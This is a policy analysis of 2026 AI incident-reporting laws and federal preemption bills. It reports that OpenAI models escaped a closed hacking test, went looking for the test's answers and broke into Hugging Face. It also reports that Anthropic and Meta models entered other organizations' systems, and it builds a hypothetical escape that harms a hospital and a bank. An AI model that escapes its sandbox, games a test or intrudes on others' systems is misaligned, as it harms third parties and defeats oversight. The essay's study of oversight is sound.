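The states and the federal government have not agreed on how quickly a developer must report a serious incident, or to whom. In the summer of 2026, AI models from several companies got into other organizations' computer systems during security tests, and most of what the public knows about these cases comes from those companies.

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

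On July 16, the AI platform Hugging Face announced an intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, having escaped from a closed test of their hacking ability and searched for the test's answers. Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

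An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities. It isn't publicly clear which ones, or when. California's Office of Emergency Services confirmed at a hearing on August 10 that SB 53 had not required a report, according to Mission Local.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began the review on July 23, examined 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The earliest dated from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27, though it could not reach one of them at first. The other two had not noticed anything. Anthropic's account, published on July 30, mentions no report to any government.

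Meta disclosed a similar case within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Unlike in the other cases, a government body ran the test and reported the problem itself.

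The companies also decided for themselves which work to stop. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later paused some work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls. Nobody outside the industry knows how many similar incidents other developers have not disclosed.

### Whether the incident counts

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, January 4, 2027, a large frontier developer in California finds that an unreleased model got out of a hacking test over the weekend. The model entered the networks of a hospital in Illinois and a bank in New York. It copied the records of 20,000 patients, all Illinois residents, and several thousand bank customers, all New York residents. The New York and Illinois laws took effect three days earlier.

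All three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody has touched the weights here.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of event, and stolen data might count as property, but two break-ins would probably fall far short of the laws' thresholds for casualties and damage.
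- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury. One injured patient would be enough.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This one doesn't require an injury.

On Monday morning the developer knows of no injury or deception, so it doesn't have to report the break-ins to any of the three states.

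The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) excludes deception only during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." A hacking test isn't designed to elicit deception, so a model that hid its escape from the developer could still trigger a report. KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The laws also don't define "loss of control," so developers could dispute whether an incident qualifies. Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had left a connection open. A developer could say that it had set up such a test badly but never lost control of the model. OpenAI would find that harder to argue because its models broke out of a closed environment.

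The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a link between the model and the state, so a court would have to decide whether a model running on servers in California was "operating" in New York when it broke into a bank there. The Illinois reporting rule has no such requirement.

### The deadlines

The developer calls both victims at noon on Monday. By 6 p.m. the bank has determined that the intrusion seriously disrupted its payments. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday the hospital tells the developer that the model disabled its medication system on Sunday night, and that a patient was hurt after getting a drug late. The developer now has good reason to believe that this is a critical safety incident, and the state deadlines start to run.

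The table shows the deadline for each report, assuming that New York licenses the bank, neither victim is publicly traded, and the New York law applies to the model.

| Deadline | Who reports | To whom | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, January 6, 6 a.m. | Bank | Its federal regulator | 36 hours after determining that an incident has seriously disrupted its business |
| Wednesday, January 6, 3 p.m. | Developer | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, if the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
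| Thursday, January 7, 6 p.m. | Bank | New York Department of Financial Services | 72 hours under the state's cybersecurity rules for financial firms |
| Friday, January 8, 3 p.m. | Developer | New York's AI office, in the same department | 72 hours |
| Friday, January 8, 3 p.m. | Developer | Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general | 72 hours |
| Wednesday, January 20 | Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
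| Friday, March 5 | Hospital | Patients, the news media and the federal health department | 60 days after discovering a breach that affects 500 or more people |
| Friday, March 12 | Hospital | Illinois's attorney general | Five business days after telling the federal health department |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the 72-hour deadline begins when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's deadline can begin the same way. California's begins when the developer discovers the incident.

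If no patient had been hurt and the model had deceived nobody, the company that developed and ran the model would have none of the duties this table lists for it. The hospital and the bank would still have to report that a model had attacked them.

The 24-hour rule has a similar gap. All three states apply it only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk, and in most cases an event doesn't count as a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt. If the developer had learned on Monday that the hospital's medication system was down, but nobody had been hurt yet, the rule would not have required it to warn anyone.

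None of the three laws requires a developer to notify the organizations its model broke into. A victim's reporting deadlines generally depend on when it learns of the intrusion, and two of Anthropic's three victims had not noticed the intrusions. If the developer waited a week to notify the hospital and the bank, they might report a week later. The developer's own deadlines also depend on discovery, so a company that rarely checks its test records will miss fewer deadlines than one that checks them daily.

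Federal rules add duties for the victims but few for the developer. The health rules protect patients' records, and the 36-hour banking rule applies to disruptions. If the model had copied customers' data without disrupting payments, the bank would not face the 36-hour deadline but would still have to tell its regulator as soon as possible. The delayed federal rule on reporting to CISA is unlikely to be in force by January 4.

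The White House accord calls for the developer to monitor its models for this kind of unintended access. By January 4, the developer should have the safety team and auditor it promised, but they report to a committee of its board, not to a government.

### What would probably happen

The developer would probably do more than the law requires, and sooner. It would stop the test at once, as Anthropic did, and its lawyers would probably call the FBI on Monday. The October warning from the White House's Super Intelligence Force would also give it good reason to tell that group. Federal officials could know about both intrusions by Monday night, almost four days before the developer's first report to a state was due.

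The two victims would probably hear about the incident on Monday or Tuesday. Anthropic took longer in July, when it identified its incidents on a Friday and notified the victims the following Monday. The weekend's delay did little obvious harm in those cases, but it could be dangerous for a hospital with a broken medication system.

The developer would probably also publish an account within a few weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in July, though no law required it. A smaller company might stay quiet if it was worried about lawsuits or losing a big customer. Staying quiet would usually be legal under the three state laws unless someone had been hurt.

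### What each recipient could do

An office that receives a report can help only if it understands the report and can act on it or pass it to someone who can.

| Recipient | May it share the report? | Can its staff assess it? | Can it order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, with the legislature, governor, federal government and "appropriate state agencies" | Partly, since it has cybersecurity staff and has hired at least one AI policy researcher | No |
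| New York's AI office | Yes, with any government body | Unclear, because the office is new, but its department has experience with banks' cybersecurity | No |
| Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | Yes, with the legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | Unclear for AI, though the agency also handles homeland security | No, but the attorney general can sue for penalties |
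| Federal bank regulator | Yes, with other regulators, under confidentiality rules | Yes for the bank's systems, less so for the model | Only the bank's activities |
| Federal health department | Yes, and it lists large breaches online | Yes for patient privacy, less so for the model | Only the hospital's conduct |
| FBI | Yes, at its discretion | Yes for the intrusion, and it can ask other agencies about the model | No general power over models, but it can seize evidence with a warrant |
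| Super Intelligence Force | No statute sets rules for it | Yes, if it brings in the NSA or CAISI | No power of its own |

California collects the reports through a portal on the web page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The public can also submit reports, so the hospital could use the portal too, but the state is only required to review reports from developers.

No one in the table could simply order the developer to stop testing the model. A state attorney general might ask a court for an emergency order under a general law, such as one on computer crime or public nuisance, but would need evidence that the danger was continuing. The Commerce Department could try to use export controls, as it did with Fable 5, but American employees could keep running the test.

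### Who would see the whole picture

The developer and the two victims would have to file eight reports with six government bodies, in addition to any urgent warning. The developer's four reports would be nearly identical. Each state asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short description, so one form could serve for all four.

The reports could still leave out important facts. No state's law requires the developer to name the organizations its model entered. The incident is reportable because a patient in Illinois was hurt, and the break-in at the bank injured nobody. The developer could therefore send New York a report about a hospital in Illinois and arguably leave out the bank in New York.

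New York's Department of Financial Services would have the bank's report by then. If the bank named the developer, the department could match its report to the developer's on Friday. Illinois's attorney general would receive the developer's report the same day, but might not get the hospital's until March. California would receive only the developer's report. On these facts, the law doesn't give any single office reports from all three: the developer, the hospital and the bank.

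The states could fill some of these gaps by sharing incident reports. New York's office may send a report to any other government body, so it could send one to Illinois. California's sharing rule, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, doesn't mention other states, and neither does Illinois's, so officials in those two states might hesitate to send a confidential report to New York. All three laws permit sharing with the federal government, but none requires it.

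The FBI would probably be the first to have accounts from the developer, the hospital and the bank, and could have all three by Tuesday evening if they all cooperated. It would not have to tell the states, and it might withhold details while it investigated. A governor could then learn what happened at the hospital from a news report.

The public might have to wait much longer for an official account. California's first yearly summary is due three days before this incident, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the incident could not be included until the January 2028 summary. New York's first summary is also due in January 2028, and Illinois's is due a year later. All the summaries will be anonymized.

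New York's AI office could fix some of this by writing rules. The law specifically mentions information after an incident and plans for sharing it. The office could require developers to list every organization whose systems a model entered and to confirm that each one knows about the incident. It could then send the list to Illinois and California the same day. But the rule would not let any of the three states order the developer to stop the test.

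## Federal bills that would divide authority over frontier AI

A federal statute could give one official both the incident reports and the power to stop a dangerous test. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a discussion draft of such a law, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. On July 23, they and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Trahan proposed revisions on November 19, about two weeks after the midterm elections. An outline for a separate SAFE AI Act appeared the same day.

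The proposals differ most in what they would leave to the states. The June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties in three areas, with no end date. The November proposals would set a federal minimum standard that states could exceed.

### Who would do what

The table compares the text of two U.S. House of Representatives bills, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

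| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had over $50 million in revenue the year before | Used more than 10^26 operations to train a model |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue the year before | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Very large developer | No such tier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
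| Who writes the rules | Commerce Department and CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Who audits | Federally licensed auditors, twice a year, for large developers | An independent auditor every year for large developers, plus licensed auditors at least twice a year for very large ones |
| Who receives incident reports | CAISI, within 15 days | The under secretary, within 72 hours |
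| What federal officials can order | Extra audits | Extra audits, and the suspension of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| What state attorneys general can do | Opt in to receive reports, then sue for penalties or compliance | The same |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, or $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |
| Expiry | Three years, for most federal duties and for the bar on state laws | None |

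The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model and disclose serious incidents to the government. Large developers would also have to register and publish a safety framework. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) that tying these duties to spending spares smaller companies.

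The spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory that has few customers. A company with $2 billion in AI spending and $60 million in revenue over three years would count as large under the FRONTIER Act but not under the state laws, which look only at the previous year's revenue. Conversely, a company with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework under California's law but would not have to under the FRONTIER Act. States could not impose that requirement themselves, because the bill's limits on state law protect AI developers of every size.

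The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better training methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to its developer.

### Licensing the auditors

Illinois will require audits but has no power to license the auditors, and Bullock expects this to reward lenient auditors. Both House texts would create federal licenses for auditors. An applicant would submit its testing methods, and officials would have to find that the methods were adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. They would have to revoke the license if the auditor lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

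Under the FRONTIER Act's exception to that last rule, an auditor could keep its license if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would give auditors a reason to record problems their clients would rather leave out, which partly offsets the pressure to please the companies that pay them.

Both texts would also protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But Bullock thinks the fear of a lawsuit is the main thing that would discourage lenient audits in Illinois. Under the federal bills, preventing lenient audits would depend almost entirely on how strictly the licensing officials did their job.

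The FRONTIER Act would require only very large developers to use a licensed auditor. For other large developers, the bill mostly repeats the Illinois rule, so the auditor would need "demonstrated competence" but no license. A company with $4 billion in revenue over three years could hire the kind of auditor that Bullock worries about, and no state could require a more qualified one.

A licensed auditor could recommend fixes but could not force a company to make them. A very large developer would have 14 days to describe its response to an auditor's recommendations, and the auditor would then have 7 days to judge whether the response was adequate. The bill sets no penalty for refusing a recommended fix, although the under secretary could write rules requiring corrective action in some circumstances. Bullock found a similar gap in the June draft and wanted Congress to put a clear penalty in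 the statute.

Auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill lets the developer, which has a strong incentive to release a risky model, make the first decision on releasing it. The developer and its customers would receive many of the benefits, while an attack made with the model could hurt people who had never used it. An auditor might weigh the benefits and risk more fairly, but the model could already be on sale by the time the auditor reported.

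### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The June draft had no such power. The procedure would work as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
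2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. Before the provisional order lapses, the secretary may issue a final order with a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time but must make a new finding each time.

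A model could be unavailable for 135 days before the secretary had to consider a renewal. Anyone who violated an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

The secretary could limit an order to particular users or uses, for example by exempting hospitals and utilities from the start. An order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, which would make the order harder to evade with a close copy.

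The bill's process for provisional orders is much closer than the June export controls to the fair statutory process that Anthropic said it wanted. The developer would get reasons for the order, a hearing and a list of conditions for lifting it, and Congress would get a copy within three days. But courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and a provisional order of that length could begin and end without a judge considering the evidence for it.

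The secretary would have to consult the under secretary, who runs the technical program, but would not need the under secretary's agreement. A secretary who doubted the danger or wanted to punish a company could therefore disregard the specialists' advice.

The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the kind of improvisation Bullock criticized in June, but officials could still use export law if they gave a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign army.

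States would have no part in these orders. A licensed auditor that found an imminent danger would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours but would not have to tell any state. If the secretary did nothing, the bill would not let a state attorney general issue an order or ask a court to enforce one. The attorney general could still try to use a general law, such as public nuisance law.

### What "specifically regulating" development means

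The June draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. It defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could keep general laws, claims for damages, and rules on what happens once a model is in use.

Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office described the draft's effect as modest. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois by making their main requirements national. The draft would also displace California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video.

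Bullock expected courts to read the clause much more broadly. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so judges would look to similar statutes. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court applied a federal law that kept states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. It held that California's ban on selling certain meat was invalid because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption under the June draft by presenting a rule on training as a condition of sale.

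Bullock thought that, on this reading, the draft would almost certainly displace both a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material and the law that replaced Colorado's first AI act. It might also displace child safety rules for chatbots if a company could comply only by changing how it trains its model. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise found that many state laws do not neatly separate development from deployment.

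Bullock was more concerned about laws that states had not yet written. Models will become more dangerous as they become more capable, and a three-year bar would have stopped states from responding in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Bullock preferred a trade that would replace state rules on catastrophic risk with stronger federal ones and leave other state AI laws alone.

### The FRONTIER Act's three areas

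The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and came close to the trade that Bullock wanted. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks
- outside audits and evaluations of that work
- reports to governments about safety or security incidents

States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, decide which AI systems their agencies buy, and enforce general laws. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

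The word "new" could still let a state argue that duties already in force may continue. The sponsors didn't intend this. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. But a court would start with the statute's text, and Congress could avoid a lawsuit over the word "new" by deleting it.

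The third area is also broader than the sponsors' description. The first two cover only catastrophic risks, but the third covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," including the failure of a safety measure. It could cover a state law that required the developer of a medical AI model to report dangerous errors to the health department. Carson may have had this kind of drafting problem in mind when he warned that the bill could affect rules that protect patients and consumers.

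Carson also pointed out that the bar on state rules would take effect immediately, while a market for auditors would take years to develop. If the sponsors reintroduced the bill and it became law on March 1, 2027, the three states' incident rules would end that day, provided courts accepted the sponsors' reading. The under secretary would have until August 28 to set up a way to report incidents, and large developers would have until March 2028 to publish frameworks and hire their first auditors. Very large developers would not need a licensed auditor until a year after the first one was ready to accept work. Congress could close these gaps by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement took effect.

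A legal challenge could make the gap permanent, because the bill has no provision for restoring the state rules if a court strikes down the federal ones. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, published on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws when the federal version might not survive court review.

The FRONTIER Act also leaves out the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. The LessWrong essay calls these the draft's best-designed section because they covered the whole industry and never expired. Bullock found them weak because they protected only people who reported a violation of federal law, and dangerous work on AI may be legal. California's broader protection would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because it governs how companies treat employees, which is not one of the three areas. An engineer in a state without such a law could report an incident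 to the under secretary but might be fired for it.

### A stricter state audit under each proposal

Suppose New York required every large frontier developer to hire a state-approved auditor every three months. The auditor would check how the developer protects unreleased models from theft and how it monitors released models for serious misuse.

| Proposal | Audit of unreleased models | Audit of released models |
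|---|---|---|
| June draft | Barred for three years | Probably allowed |
| FRONTIER Act | Barred, with no end date | Barred, with no end date |
| November proposals | Allowed in addition to the federal rules | Allowed in addition to the federal rules |

The FRONTIER Act would affect fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but it would do more to block New York's audit requirement. The June draft focused on the period before release, so New York could probably have kept half of its audit. The FRONTIER Act covers outside audits of catastrophic risk at every stage.

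California's SB 27 would limit computing power for AI research. The June draft would almost certainly have barred it, because SB 27 regulates development. The FRONTIER Act would stop New York from ordering an extra audit, but it would not expressly bar SB 27, which is not mainly about disclosure, audits or incident reports. The Act might therefore let California slow the whole industry. A developer could still argue that SB 27 conflicts with federal policy or places too great a burden on interstate commerce, but would have no clear clause to rely on.

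Under a federal minimum standard, both state laws could remain in force unless they weakened or conflicted with it. If the federal rule kept the FRONTIER Act's schedule of two assessments a year, a very large developer could face six a year under both laws, or four if New York accepted the two federal assessments in place of its own. The three state laws already have clauses for accepting some federal requirements, so New York could write one for audits.

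### Arguments over a single national rule

The sponsors argue that developers need to know what the law requires and that fifty versions of it would waste effort. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, said it would provide uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork." The three existing laws are so similar that they hardly form a patchwork yet, but the bills before California's legislature make it reasonable to worry that one could develop.

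Trahan's office also argued that a national rule need not depend on federal officials alone. It compared the June draft to the Clean Air Act and a children's privacy law, both of which states help enforce, and said the states' help keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure."

House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment." Bullock replied that no better federal framework existed, though he opposed passing the draft as written. Sacha Haworth, who runs the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

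Haworth's phrase also fits the FRONTIER Act's three areas, although that ceiling would be higher in some respects than the states' present rules. Licensed auditors, daily penalties and a duty to report thefts that have not yet hurt anyone all go beyond what the three states require. But the states could not raise the ceiling later. The June draft's bar on state laws would have expired after three years. The FRONTIER Act's bar would last until Congress acted, and Congress has found it much harder than the states to pass AI laws.

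State officials have a similar reason to object. Attorneys general have opposed a ban on state AI laws and also asked Congress for a national framework, so many of them seem to want federal rules without losing their own powers. The FRONTIER Act would let them enforce the law in court but not change it. That arrangement worked for nutrition labels, but labeling requirements change slowly, while the dangers from frontier models have changed several times in 2026 alone.

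Developers have the opposite objections. A minimum standard would add federal duties while leaving developers subject to stricter state ones, so it offers little of the certainty that makes regulation attractive to industry. The FRONTIER Act offers more certainty, but a very large developer would have to pay for two kinds of audit and could face a suspension that no court would review for weeks.

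### Testing the designs

#### A common goal

None of the bill texts sets a safety outcome that state and federal officials could check together. The June draft would declare AI development a matter of "national economic significance and international competitiveness," which is an argument for uniform rules, not a safety goal. The FRONTIER Act's test of whether benefits outweigh risks is closer, but two governments could apply it to the same model and disagree. A goal of no frontier model thefts in a given year would be much easier to check.

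#### One place for reports

The FRONTIER Act does well on this test. The under secretary would receive incident reports, audit results, registrations and quarterly summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. In the earlier example of a model that breaks into a hospital and a bank, the developer would probably have to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Attorneys general in California, New York and Illinois could receive the same report, which would not have to name the hospital or the bank unless the under secretary required that by rule.

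Under both texts, a developer must report the most urgent incidents, those that threaten death or serious injury, to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The ordinary reporting rule applies "except as provided" in that urgent rule. Read literally, this exception would let a developer report its most dangerous incident to law enforcement and never tell the office responsible for AI security. Congress could fix this flaw by requiring both reports.

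The June draft would have covered more incidents in one respect, because it counted any failure of a model's safeguards. It would probably have required a report on the Fable 5 problem in June. It could also have given CAISI more reports than it could handle, because people often find ways around safeguards. The FRONTIER Act dropped this category and added deceptive model behavior that shows a higher catastrophic risk.

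#### Power to act

Only the FRONTIER Act would let a federal official stop a model. But it authorizes no specific budget for this work, and its fees would cover only the cost of registering developers. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, nearly seven times what Trahan's office gave as CAISI's current funding, $15 million. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. The new under secretary could therefore have broad legal powers but too few specialists to use them well.

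#### A role for states when federal enforcement is weak

State attorneys general could sue under either text, but federal officials could block or delay their suits. The FRONTIER Act lets attorneys general opt in under rules that the under secretary "may" write. If the under secretary never wrote them, the Commerce Department could argue that no state had the right to sue. A federal lawsuit would also pause a state's case over the same violations. The state could continue only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits, so a federal settlement with a small penalty might end the state's case.

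A minimum standard would pass this test most easily, since a state could enforce its own law whatever the federal government did. A common goal, a single office to collect reports and the power to stop a model would have to come from the federal duties attached to the standard. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and licensed auditors could work just as well under a minimum standard, because neither requires states to give up their own audits. The exclusive rule is there mainly to win industry and Republican support.

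### After the midterms

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 expires, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The June draft was meant only to gather comments. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, so its effect on state law will depend on wording its supporters have not settled.

Democrats won the Senate in the elections and take control in January, so they have less reason to accept a bar on state laws in exchange for federal safety rules. Ted Cruz, who led the Senate effort to block state AI laws in 2025, will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. But Democrats will still need some Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require in the Senate, and President Trump could veto the result. In March the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all, and a minimum standard would do almost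 the opposite.

Several committees could also claim jurisdiction over frontier AI. The June draft would have sent CAISI's yearly reports to the House science committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The FRONTIER Act would send yearly reports on the market for auditors to the House Energy and Commerce Committee instead of the science committee. It would have the secretary notify both chambers' judiciary committees of emergency orders as well. The midterms have left unsettled which committee will take the lead. The choice could affect the legislation, because a science committee might concentrate on testing and standards, while a judiciary committee might care more about due process and the states' right to sue.

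The FRONTIER Act's sponsor and five original cosponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats, which is the best evidence that a compromise is possible. One cosponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, and argued that such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors." The sponsors agree on disclosure and outside checks, but the next Congress faces the harder question of whether a state may require more.
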